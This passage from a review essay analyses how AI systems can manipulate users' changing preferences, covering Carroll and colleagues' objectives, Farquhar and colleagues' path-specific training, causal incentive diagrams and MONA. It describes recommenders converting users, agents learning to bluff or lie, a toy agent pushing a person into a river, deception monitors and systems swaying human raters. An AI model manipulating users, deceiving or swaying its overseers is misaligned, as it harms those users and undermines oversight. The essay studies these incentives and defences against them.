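The real-time objective is the one that leads the AI system to convert Bob over three steps. The argument for it is that only the person living through a moment should judge that moment. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning approximately optimize this objective, because each click or minute of viewing reflects the viewer's preferences at the time.

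This objective can also conflict with what a person wants even when all versions of that person agree. The following example takes its numbers from one in the paper and adds a story. Suppose a chatbot can flatter a woman, and flattery puts her in a mood where she rates everything 20 points higher. In either mood, she would rather it didn't flatter her.

| Judged by | No flattery | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
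| Her ordinary mood | 5 | 0 |
| Her flattered mood | 25 | 20 |

Over three steps, the real-time objective totals 15 if the chatbot never flatters her and 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 if it flatters her twice and then stops, so the chatbot flatters her. Yet both versions of her score that policy below no flattery. Her ordinary self gives flattery 5 and no flattery 15, and her flattered self gives them 65 and 75. Someone could still defend the chatbot by arguing that a better mood is worth having. That defense holds if the extra 20 points measure happiness, but not if flattery just makes her score more generously. The real-time objective relies on a point meaning the same in both moods, which isn't necessary when each version compares the policies using her own scores.

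The final objective judges everything by the person's preferences at the end. The rationale is that people often understand their lives better in hindsight, but this objective gives a system even more reason to influence them. One step is enough to make influencing Bob worthwhile, because the converted Bob scores his conversion at 100, while the unconverted Bob would score inaction at 10. The best policy for Derek is odd. It keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then lets him stop, which brings back the ambitious Derek, who approves of all those years of poetry.

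With the myopic objective, the system considers only the present step, so it never lowers Bob's score now to gain from his later preferences. It leaves the natural Bob alone, because that scores 10 rather than −100. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system meets him, it keeps him one, because that scores 100 rather than −100. It also pushes Derek towards poetry, which his ambitious self welcomes from the first step.

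### Scoring by earlier or ideal values

Derek's case shows one way the initial objective can fail. It can also fail by keeping people at the values they had when the system learned them, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If the system learns Bob's values when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow recovers his natural values, it will convert him again, regardless of what he now wants. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned its patient's values while he still endorsed his unhealthy ways of thinking might keep encouraging them.

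Lock-in can involve changes much less dramatic than a conversion. Carroll and colleagues imagine two cooks in a video game, a human who likes delivering plates and a robot that serves the human's initial tastes. In their model, doing a job makes the human enjoy it more. The human passes an onion and could drop it in a pot on the way back, which would help both of them score. But the human might then start to enjoy handling onions and deliver fewer plates, so the robot has a reason to stand in the human's way.

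Carroll and colleagues doubt that relearning the person's values from time to time would always solve this, since someone whom the system has kept in one state may ask to stay there. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) examines a related problem in a whole population. In its model, every user has a personal assistant that keeps updating its own picture of the user's values. The assistant draws the user towards that picture, which is always a little out of date, while experience draws the user towards the values that best fit current circumstances.

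Suppose those best-fitting values drift at a steady speed *v*. Let *w* be how fast people learn from experience, α how strongly assistants pull, and λ how fast assistants update. If all users are alike and nothing happens at random, the model's equations imply that people's values lag behind their circumstances by

(*v* ÷ *w*) × (1 + α ÷ λ)

With the invented values *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1, the lag without assistants is 0.1. With α = 0.1 and slow updating, at λ = 0.05, it is 0.3. Updating ten times as fast reduces it to 0.12. In this model, frequent relearning therefore removes most of the lag that assistants add, but the lag stays above 0.1 as long as assistants have any pull.

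Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants which follow people's values with a fixed strength risk locking those values in, and that more adaptive assistants may be better. Their model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values, so it shows what that pull would do but isn't evidence that real assistants exert it. The model also counts people as better off when their values fit their circumstances. By that measure, somebody who resisted a cruel new norm would be worse off, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can be morally necessary.

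The privileged objective treats one set of values, θ\*, as correct, rather than relying on the person's initial or final values. These might be the values a person would have if she knew more and thought faster, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2004. If the designers choose well, a system that serves those values may do nothing wrong. But they have to choose without being able to ask a fully informed Bob what he values. Even a good choice does not guarantee that the person keeps the chosen values. If θ\* is Derek's ambition, for example, the system will serve that ambition by changing him so that he no longer has it.

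### Staying close to natural change

The natural shifts objective scores each step using the values a person would have had by then without the system. If similar viewers had a 30% chance of coming to prefer clips on their own by a given step, a video site would score a clip at that step by giving 30% of the weight to a clip-lover's opinion and 70% to a documentary-lover's. This allows for tastes that change on their own, so the site has less reason to keep viewers' tastes where they started.

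But this objective will not help a person improve on her natural course unless the values she would hold along that course already favour the improvement. It also does not prevent influence. Without the assistant's influence, Derek would remain an ambitious man who writes nothing, and by that man's values the assistant should make him a poet.

The constrained objective closes this gap by letting the system pursue real-time reward only through policies that do not influence the person at all. That protects both Bob and Derek. It would also rule out the mathematics tutor. Beliefs are part of a person's cognitive state, so a student who learns percentages sooner because of the tutor has left her natural path. In most of the paper's examples, inaction is the only policy that meets the constraint.

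### Requiring every version to agree

Carroll and colleagues' last proposal permits influence if no version of the person would object. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Every version of herself she could become must consider the policy at least as good as the system doing nothing. This resembles a rule in game theory that no party to a deal should wish they had stayed out of it.

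Inaction always passes, because it ties with itself. Carroll and colleagues add Pareto efficiency so that the system doesn't choose inaction needlessly. Among the policies that pass, the system must pick one for which no alternative is better for some version and worse for none. The two conditions together make up ParetoUD.

One advantage is that each version compares only its own scores. The converted Bob would gain no influence by multiplying all his scores by a thousand, whereas under real-time reward he would benefit from exaggerating.

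Bob gets no conspiracy theories under this rule, because his natural self gives three steps of inaction a score of 30 and anything else less. Derek's assistant must leave him alone too, because the unhappy poet he could become would veto the poetry. However, the rule permits some influence. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook and the teacher Taylor might become each prefer their own career, but both of them, and the Taylor who is still stuck, think that staying stuck is worst. The AI system may therefore encourage either career, and ParetoUD does not determine which.

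The man with a fear of lifts shows how much can depend on a single opinion. Suppose his chatbot can leave the fear alone, treat it gradually, or teach him to arrange his life so that he never needs a lift. Under these policies, he could remain afraid, be cured, or become content to avoid lifts. The numbers are invented and show the total score that each version of him gives each policy.

| Judged by | Do nothing | Treat the fear | Teach avoidance |
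|---|---|---|---|
| The frightened man | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| The cured man | 0 | 10 | −4 |
| The contented avoider | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Treatment passes because all three versions of the man prefer it to inaction, and Pareto efficiency rules out inaction for the same reason. Teaching avoidance fails because the cured man objects to it. The chatbot therefore has to treat him.

Suppose instead that the contented avoider gives treatment −1, because he thinks it is very unpleasant and pointless, and the other numbers stay the same. Treatment now fails as well as avoidance, so the chatbot may only do nothing, even though the man came to it for help and would be delighted with the cure.

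The version with the veto would exist only if the chatbot taught him avoidance, which it isn't allowed to do. He has a say only because the chatbot is able to produce him. In general, the more ways a system can change people, the more versions of them have to agree before it may do anything. If designers removed the chatbot's ability to teach avoidance, the contented avoider would drop out of Θ and treatment would pass again.

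Another remedy would be to consult only the versions of a person that exist under a given policy. Paul and Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by her own judgement afterwards. Pettigrew objected that an illegitimate nudge might have manipulated that judgement, and suggested requiring her approval both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues describe their condition as a generalisation of Pettigrew's. In the lift example, his narrower test would permit the treatment, which the frightened man and the cured man both like. But it would also permit teaching avoidance, which the frightened man rates at 2 and the contented avoider at 6. The cured man objected to teaching avoidance, but the test would not consult him because he never exists under that policy.

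### Unanimous approval of a bad method

An example in the paper's appendix shows another weakness of ParetoUD. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His AI system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and so drinks two. Carroll and colleagues list this policy among those that ParetoUD selects, and mark it as hard to assess.

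It passes because every version of Charlie considers two units of water closer to the target than one. The anxiety doesn't affect the comparison, because each version judges every outcome with its own level of worry. That worry lowers all of the version's scores equally, and the calm Charlie who wants two units doesn't feel it at all. In the model, people can score actions and results but can't directly score a change in themselves. Explicit meta-preferences would be needed for that.

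*Constructive Alignment* makes the opposite criticism, that ParetoUD is too cautious. It argues that the rule would often recommend inaction in real situations, and that robustness alone makes alignment trivial. The worry about caution is fair, and Carroll and colleagues share it. But *Constructive Alignment* is not quite right that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, but it isn't Pareto efficient when another option is better for every version. ParetoUD therefore doesn't allow Taylor's assistant to leave Taylor stuck, or the chatbot to do nothing in the first example of the lifts.

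How often a better option exists depends on how much the possible versions of a person disagree. They may agree about having a broken boiler fixed, but they are less likely to agree about religion, politics or how to spend an evening, which are the kinds of things a feed chooses among all day. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action a system could take is unambiguously good, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all.

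### Diana and Bob

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. She rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. When she has energy, she wants to be nudged, even at times when she will be too tired to like it. She then rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100.

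Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, and actions change her in the same way they change him. An objective that depends only on the scores and on how people change must therefore treat the two alike. Real-time reward converts Bob and nudges Diana, while ParetoUD leaves both alone. Anyone who thinks the right answer is to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone cannot get it from any objective of this kind.

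This argument applies more widely than the separate counterexamples, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that Diana's case really is different, which is a matter of judgement. She may have good reasons for wanting to be left in peace, and Carroll and colleagues admit that nudging her risks being paternalistic. The second is that a system would in practice learn the same numbers for both cases. If the description also included the facts that the conspiracy theories are false and that exercise is good for Diana, an objective could use them. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers can write down every fact that matters in every situation.

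*Constructive Alignment* tries to supply some of the missing structure. It treats a person's preferences as layers, from passing wants to lasting values, and proposes several restrictions on the policies a system may use. One, inner coherence, limits how much conflict between the layers may build up over time. Another, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person may be when she looks back with her final preferences.

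Inner coherence might distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, since exercise probably brings what she wants this evening closer to what she values in general, but a fanatic can also be very coherent. Reflective endorsement would not distinguish them, because the converted Bob looks back with complete satisfaction. It has the same weakness as the final objective, though it is a limit on the system rather than its goal. Ruling out Bob's case would depend mostly on another of the paper's requirements, that people's values should stay "epistemically grounded", which conspiracy theories presumably violate. Somebody would then have to decide what counts as well grounded, and how much conflict or regret is too much.

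*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also accepts that somebody has to make such judgements. It discusses which moral preferences an AI system should follow when people's answers shift over time, and separates legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. If someone's answers change because she has thought the matter through, the system should give the later answers weight, perhaps by counting them more heavily in training. If her answers merely fluctuate, the paper suggests training methods that tolerate noise. That seems sensible for a survey about moral dilemmas, but the documentary viewer's change of taste was neither deliberation nor noise, so it is not obvious which approach fits her case.

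### What the counterexamples prove

Carroll and colleagues show that each of the eight objectives can fail, but they do not prove that every possible objective must. They mention another candidate, minimising the greatest regret that any version of the person could have. They expect it to fail too, because it compares the regrets of different versions, but they do not analyse it in detail. Pettigrew's proposal to weight past, present and future selves is also not among the eight. Carroll and colleagues consider it a significant step forward, but worry that a person who reconsidered the weights at every decision might end up with inconsistent plans.

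Most of the examples have only one or two states of the world, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers to bring out a problem. Such examples are enough for a counterexample, but they don't show how often the problem would arise. An objective that goes wrong in Derek's case might work well for a navigation app. Whether a result counts as a failure is also a moral judgement. The researchers label each result desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, and say that readers may disagree.

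They also assume that the system knows what every version of a person would value and how each action would change her. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since Bob's two selves still disagree even when everyone knows all the facts. That seems right about the moral problem, but the practical problem is harder still, because an assistant may not even know what its user values today. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests this with months of generated conversation in which events in a user's life change her preferences without her saying so. One of the possible answers is her old preference, and an assistant that picks it has missed the change.

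The comparison does show that designers who leave the choice to the training method are still making one. A company that rewards clicks judges each moment by the viewer's preferences at that moment, while one that asks for a rating at the end judges everything by the viewer's final preferences. Carroll and colleagues think designers are left with a trade-off. They can allow only influence that no version of the person would reject, and accept that the system will often do nothing, or they can decide which influence is acceptable and accept that they will sometimes be wrong.

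They are still cautiously optimistic. People help friends, pupils and patients change without a theory of what is best for a changing self, and mostly do so in ways that others find acceptable. Societies hold elections even though no voting system can meet every reasonable demand. An AI system might likewise make acceptable trade-offs without having the right formula.

This hope is reasonable, but human help has safeguards that Bob's system may not have. A friend who nags Diana at the wrong moment bothers only her and hears about it at once. Bob's system could make the same mistake with all its users, and those it had converted would give it 100.

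## Designing systems with no incentive to manipulate

A designer who cannot decide which version of Bob should judge his AI system could try to make the decision unnecessary. Farquhar and colleagues propose training a system so that it gets no reward for changing a person. If nobody knows which tastes a video site ought to encourage, the site can be designed with no incentive to encourage any. Otherwise, designers would have to specify which preferences users should have, which Farquhar and colleagues call an "unenviable task".

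### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a woman who is undecided about a new tram line reads a news app every morning. The app's designers could have any of three aims.

- They could give the app no incentive to change her view. It then picks articles she will find worth reading, and scores no better if she comes to support the tram or oppose it. An article may still change her mind.
- They could make the app try not to change her view. It then passes over a good article because the article would probably persuade her.
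- They could make the app keep her view as it is. If a neighbour wins her over, the app looks for articles that will make her undecided again.

Farquhar and colleagues pursue only the first aim. The penalty on preference shifts that Carroll and colleagues tested in 2022 and the cap on influence in *Constructive Alignment* serve the second aim, because both limit how far a system moves a person, whatever its reason. (*Constructive Alignment* suggests that where nobody can observe her preferences, designers could compare how she would act in one fixed situation.) A system with the first aim interferes least with a person's life, but it also gives the least assurance about how she will turn out.

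### Diagrams of what affects what

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to find incentives, which engineers must do before they can remove them. Each node is a decision the system makes, a quantity it tries to maximise, or some other feature of the world. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop. An arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides.

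Their example is a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. It has these arrows:

- original opinions → model of the user's opinions → posts to show
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts to show → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts to show → clicks

The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if controlling that variable is a means of getting reward. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the test by imagining two copies of the system's decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy can make a difference to the reward, the system has the incentive. In symbols, there is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and some decision *d*,

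E[U, with X as *d* would make it] ≠ E[U]

where U is the total reward.

Everitt and Carey's group proved that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. Such a path runs through the user's influenced opinions but not through her original ones. The recommender would do better if her original opinions were more convenient, but no choice of posts can change what she thought before she arrived.

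Without a path, there is no incentive, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible, because the analyst has not specified how strong each effect is. The method therefore gives a yes-or-no answer and cannot rank two recommenders by how much each would gain from changing people.

In the clicks example, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing her opinions then no longer affects the reward, but the system still has an incentive to show her posts she would like.

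Koen Holtman worked out what this changes, in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A site suggests up to five posts, one after another, and a user who ignores a suggestion leaves. She follows a suggestion about cats half of the time. She follows the first one about pandas only 40% of the time, but if she does, she becomes so fond of pandas that she follows all the others. The expected number of clicks is

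cats: 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.063 + 0.031 ≈ 0.97

pandas: 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2

A site rewarded for real clicks will show pandas. A site that uses her original opinions will show cats, because it gives every panda post a 40% chance, for a total of 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.026 + 0.010 ≈ 0.66.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from controlling something. It proves that both require the same kind of path. On that account, cutting the path means that the site cannot intend to change her opinions. A definition of manipulation that requires such intent would therefore rule out manipulation by the redesigned site in advance, but a definition that covers any significant change in a person might not.

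### Delicate and stable states

Farquhar and colleagues divide the world into a robust part, which a system may use freely, and a *delicate* part. A state is delicate if it is both *subtle* (hard to specify a reward for) and *manipulable* (easily harmed by deliberate action). Their example is a person's political beliefs.

A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of its possible values, as with political views, or there may be one that designers cannot be trusted to write down. Designers may be unable to enforce a good reward, for example if the system can tamper with the software that calculates it. The law may forbid the reward, as it might forbid rewarding a trading program for moving a market price. Or people may want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without regard to political consequences.

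Removing a system's incentive to manipulate a delicate state protects that state only from deliberate action. For safety, the state must also be *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives fumbling and even being used as a mallet. Similarly, software that makes a programmer type "Delete my_repo" before it erases a project prevents accidental deletion but would not stop a saboteur.

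They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and others pull them in many directions. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues partly supports this, since the algorithmic feed changed people's priorities but not their party allegiance. Stability may also differ between people. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* models "reactive" users, who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their tastes, and cites surveys in which real users report choosing strategically. Such users' tastes should be more stable than those of users who absorb whatever they see.

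A recommender that keeps learning can also make a temporary side effect last, as happened after the short public-interest campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. One such example can show that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no comparable way to prove that a state is stable, and they call stability a matter of degree.

### Deriving the path-specific objective

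Redrawing one arrow is enough when a system makes a single choice, but over many steps the delicate state and the rest of the world affect each other. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls a path-specific effect, the part of an action's effect that travels along chosen arrows. They train the system on a path-specific objective, which counts only the reward an action produces through paths that avoid the delicate state.

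Here *a* is the action under consideration, Z is the later values of the delicate state, and π is the policy the system expects to follow afterwards. The derivation has five steps.

1. Choose a default action, *ā*, on which the result may depend, as it does with any baseline.
2. Work out how the delicate state would develop after the default. Call this Z(*ā*).
3. Delete the arrows into the later delicate state, both from the system's actions and from the robust part of the world. The second set has to go because the system could otherwise reach a viewer's tastes indirectly, for instance through what her friends share.
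4. Calculate the total reward if the system takes *a*, holding the delicate state at Z(*ā*) and letting everything else respond to *a*.
5. Subtract the same total for the default.

The result is

U(*a*, π, Z(*ā*)) − U(*ā*, π, Z(*ā*))

The second term is the same for every action, so the system only has to maximise the first. No path now runs from its action through Z to the reward, so by the path criterion it has no incentive to control Z. It can still observe a person's tastes and serve them. But the incentive returns if the value used for Z depends, even indirectly, on the action under consideration.

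The documentary viewer's case illustrates the calculation, using the same invented numbers as before. Watching clips changes her taste, but watching a documentary does not. The example assumes that her later viewing depends only on her taste and that the default is the documentary.

| Shown tonight | Minutes tonight | Later minutes, real taste | Ordinary total | Later minutes, taste held at default | Path-specific total |
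|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Clips | 50 | 70 | 120 | 40 | 90 |

The ordinary site shows clips and the modified site shows the documentary. The modified site would still show the documentary if clips were the default, since the totals would then be 130 and 120.

Now suppose clips would keep her watching for 70 minutes tonight. Their path-specific total rises to 110, so the modified site shows them, and her taste changes just as it would have on the ordinary site. The site no longer gains from the change, but she still loses interest in documentaries.

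Several earlier proposals are versions of this method. Using a frozen model of a user's preferences, as in the clicks example, amounts to holding Z fixed. Krueger and colleagues' method of moving recommenders between groups of users is a looser version, which weakens the incentive without removing it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all these proposals also implicitly rely on stability. Kasirzadeh and Evans are less hopeful about recommenders. They analysed user tampering with the same kind of diagram and argued that remedies for similar tampering problems would not work for it.

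### Barging

In the paper's simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is so slow that it earns the agent a reward of only 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing in it, beside a river. The agent can take either way or push the person into the water, which earns nothing in itself but clears the short way.

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. A designer who saw this could add a penalty of 11 for barging, which would reduce the total to −1 and make the long way the better choice. Farquhar and colleagues agree that this would work here, but their method is for cases where nobody can write the penalty down. They chose an example with an obvious penalty so that readers could see whether the agent behaved well.

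The designers treat the person's position as delicate, meaning that the agent should have no incentive to change it. They calculate the agent's reward as if the person stayed on the path, even if the agent barges them out of the way. The short way then earns nothing and the long way earns 1, so the agent takes the long way.

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Reward with the penalty for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
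| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long way, or the short way if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last row shows how having no incentive differs from trying to keep things as they are. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, including a random mistake by the agent, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues say that this is often what people want, since the agent responds to new circumstances without having tried to create them.

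It is also a rather cold way to behave. Even if the agent could pull the person out, it would have no reason to, because the person's position doesn't affect its reward. Someone who wanted the agent to look after people would have to reward that separately, which means specifying what is good for those people.

### The recommender simulation

The second test uses a simulation that Krueger and colleagues built, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks predict which type of article each user will click on, and earn a point when they are right. Users who click become more loyal and so appear more often, and all users become a little more interested in what they are shown. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. Over time, this selects for networks that retain predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

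Farquhar and colleagues treated tastes as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a company should not try to change what people like but may earn their loyalty with good service. When choosing which networks to copy, they scored each one as if tastes had followed a baseline. They tried three baselines, in which tastes stayed fixed, drifted by a simple rule, or developed as they would under random recommendations.

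Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in tastes, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

But tastes kept drifting. An accurate recommender shows people the topics they already like, which in this simulation makes them like those topics more, whether or not the recommender gains from it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Krueger and colleagues' method of moving recommenders between groups limited the drift at first, because it slowed learning. Later, it made the recommenders more accurate, and tastes drifted further. In a setting like this, removing the incentive deals with only part of the change.

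The researchers measured drift as the distance from users' starting tastes, which is an odd measure for a method that does not try to keep tastes where they started. The result does show that the incentive had been adding to the drift, but not that users ended up with better tastes. Unlike in the barging example, the researchers had no ideal score to compare with, because they did not know what good tastes would be.

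### Side effects that pay

Some side effects are worse than random ones because the actions that earn the reward also cause them. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user who would be radicalised by the content that is most interesting to her given her present views. A system with no incentive to change her views would still show it to her.

Derek, the would-be poet, is a similar case. Carroll and colleagues (2024) place the path-specific method under their natural shifts objective, by which Derek's assistant should make him a poet. The assistant earns its reward because he writes poetry and the ambitious Derek would have approved. That reward doesn't depend on any change in his values, so removing the causal paths that run through such changes leaves the assistant with the same incentive to make him a poet, with his later misery as a side effect.

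Indifference can also remove a reason to treat people well. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait gets more engagement at first but leaves users disillusioned with the site. A system that counts this loss may learn to avoid clickbait. But if the designers have classed users' disillusionment as delicate, the system ignores the loss and serves clickbait. The paper's natural shifts objective has this result.

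Armstrong and Gorman describe a subtler failure, in which the system keeps behaving as if it had an incentive to manipulate. A mobile game that earns money by selling weapons can match a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon, so that she loses, blames her equipment and buys the weapon. They cite a patent for this kind of matching. To remove the incentive, the designers predict her purchases from her original opinion of the weapons.

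This works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy one that is more expensive but no better. The player originally knows the two are equally good, so the system predicts she will buy the cheaper one whichever opponent she meets, and it gains nothing by showing her the flashy one.

In a variation of this example, a flashy mace replaces the flashy sword. Watching an opponent use a mace raises her opinion of maces, but it also teaches her how to fight with one. In the system's data, the change in opinion and the learning always occur together, so the system can predict purchases just as accurately from what she has learned, ignoring her opinion. When the designers substitute her original opinion, the prediction stays the same, so the system keeps pushing the mace.

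More data might help, but only data about unusual players, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks but thinks it no better than the sword. The system would then base its treatment of everyone on a few eccentrics. Everitt, replying for the group behind the diagrams, agreed that a variable may be open to influence even when the system has no incentive to control it, which was why the group had added the word "instrumental" to "control incentive". Armstrong answered that the danger was greater, since the system could learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the player. Both seem right, because the theorem is true of a system whose model has the correct arrows, but the game's system has learned a model that fits its data and has the wrong arrows.

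### What experiments cannot measure

The path-specific objective also requires a quantity that experiments usually cannot measure. Suppose tonight's clip affects what the documentary viewer's friends send her tomorrow. Their messages affect how long she stays on the site, a route the objective counts, and they also affect her tastes, a route it excludes. To measure the first route alone, researchers would need her viewing to respond to one set of messages and her tastes to another, which no experiment can arrange. Farquhar and colleagues note that this difficulty disappears for effects that last a single step, and that a simulation can avoid it with further assumptions. A company that used a simulation would be relying on its model of how people behave.

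It would also have to observe, at least partly, the beliefs or tastes it wants to protect. Holtman points out that a recommender usually observes only a user's clicks, which already reflect the posts it has shown her. Training the prediction model on one post per user would avoid this, but would throw away most of the data and might make the recommendations much worse.

Language models are easier in one respect, because researchers can run the same model twice on the same question. *Resist and Update* (2026) applies a related idea to models that change their answers under pressure, such as when a user insists. It identifies the internal components that affect the model's answer, stated confidence and caveats, and moves them towards the values they would have had without the pressure. The models then resisted pressure but still responded to evidence. This worked in three families of models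 and carried over to a separate test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A version that needed only one run lost some of the benefit. The method protects the model's answers rather than its user's beliefs, but a chatbot that doesn't change its answer under pressure has one less way of misleading people.

Even a correct diagram can mislead an auditor who looks at one component at a time. Many systems have an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which scores them. The actor's reward is the critic's score, which depends directly on the action. No path from action to reward runs through the state of the world, so by the criterion the actor has no incentive to control that state. But the critic has learned to predict real reward, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world to get more of it. A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks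 could go wrong in the same way if its prediction model has learned which posts bring users back for months.

Designers should check how a system behaves as well as how it is diagrammed. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis of diagrams descriptive, and proposes to measure whether adding an incentive to a system changes what it does. An incentive that never enters the system's decision has no effect, however well it is described. If a site claims to have removed an incentive, the same test could measure whether removing it changed the system's behaviour.

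Carroll and colleagues (2023) distinguish removing an incentive, for instance by limiting what a system can do to people, from hiding it by training the system as if its actions had no effect on them. The path-specific method hides the incentive. People's real tastes still affect how long they watch, so a company that later tunes its system on real viewing time will bring the incentive back.

### Losing influence that people want

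*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested the method on two small games. In the first, the system controls a fighter that is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. An opponent cannot see whether the fighter is strong, but sees whether it defends or retreats, and attacks if it retreats. The fighter gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

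An honest fighter earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 on average. One that always defends, which means bluffing when weak, earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, so ordinary training teaches the fighter to bluff. When the researchers removed the effect that the fighter's action had on its reward through the opponent's decision, the fighter could earn only the point for a suitable action, and it learned to be honest.

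In the second game, a partner bets on a number that only the system can see. The system earns its reward only through the partner's bet, and one time in ten it would earn more by reporting the wrong number. Removing rewards that come through the partner's decision prevents the lie, but it leaves the system with no reward at all, so the system learns nothing and the partner gets no useful information. According to the paper, a system trained this way will not try to persuade, teach or coordinate with anyone.

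The researchers compared this with a "shield", a monitor that rejects any policy that deceives the partner and accepts the best of the rest. In the second game, the shielded system learned to report the number honestly. But the shield needed a precise definition of deception and a safe policy to start from. It also had to check every possible situation, which is feasible only in a very small game. The path-specific method needed no definition of deception, so it could not distinguish a lie from a useful report. Designers who want a system to keep good influence and drop bad influence have to specify the difference.

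The loss matters most for products meant to influence people, such as the educational assistants and therapy chatbots that Carroll and colleagues (2024) mention. People may also welcome changes in their tastes that they did not ask a product to make.

### Deciding what is delicate

A designer can avoid some of this loss by protecting only some of a user's beliefs and feelings. The mathematics tutor's designers could class a student's knowledge of percentages as robust and her political views and self-respect as delicate. The tutor could then earn reward by teaching her, but not by making her ashamed of low marks, even if shame would raise them. This is an advantage over a rule against all influence, and it doesn't require anyone to judge each lesson.

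The man with a fear of lifts is harder to help in this way. His fear has to count as robust, since he is using the chatbot to get rid of it, while his wish to please the chatbot should count as delicate. His answers to the weekly questionnaire depend on both. The designers would have to estimate what he would have answered if the chatbot had not made him so eager to please, and they cannot observe either state directly. Carroll and colleagues (2023) add that a person's beliefs and preferences are hard to separate cleanly, and that an AI system may not represent them separately.

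The people who judge a system's work may need protection too. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the path criterion to a method for training language models that looks only one step ahead and bases each step's reward partly on an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. It proves that a system trained this way has no control incentive over later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it one over all of them. The system still has an incentive to sway the overseer now, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. If the rater's beliefs are a delicate state, the method does not protect them.

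The designer therefore has to decide how much to class as delicate, which resembles deciding how broadly to define manipulation. If all of a person's beliefs, moods and tastes count as delicate, the system will not pursue most of the influence people want, just as a broad definition of manipulation would condemn that influence. Protecting only political views, however, would leave a video site free to profit from making people lonely. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice "a complicated ethical decision".

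This decision may still be easier than defining manipulation. The designer has to list the parts of a person that a system should not benefit from changing, but does not have to say which changes would be good or where persuasion becomes manipulation. A Republican and a Democrat could agree that a news feed should not benefit from moving anyone's politics in either direction, but they would be less likely to agree on whether a particular article had manipulated its readers.

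## Short planning horizons and training on human feedback

To use a path-specific objective, designers have to decide which parts of a person to protect and model how those parts would have developed. They can avoid both steps by shortening the planning horizon, the number of future steps of reward that a system takes into account in training. A site that counts all of the documentary viewer's future viewing time may gain by changing her taste, but a site that counts only tonight's viewing time gains nothing from what she will like next year.

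Researchers have given conflicting advice about how far ahead AI systems should plan. Krueger and colleagues argued for keeping systems short-sighted. But Everitt's group described systems that had an incentive to influence people even when planning only one step ahead, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to get rid of clickbait. Carroll and colleagues (2024) reconcile these views by distinguishing three effects of the planning horizon.

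### What a shorter horizon changes

With a shorter horizon, a system can learn fewer kinds of influence. A recommender might draw someone into a long video series and rely on her reluctance to waste the hours she has already spent, but it cannot do that in one step. If the plan takes thirty evenings and the training horizon is only ten, the system cannot carry out the full plan in training, so it cannot learn that the plan works. The same limit also prevents a system from learning to teach a student something that takes thirty lessons.

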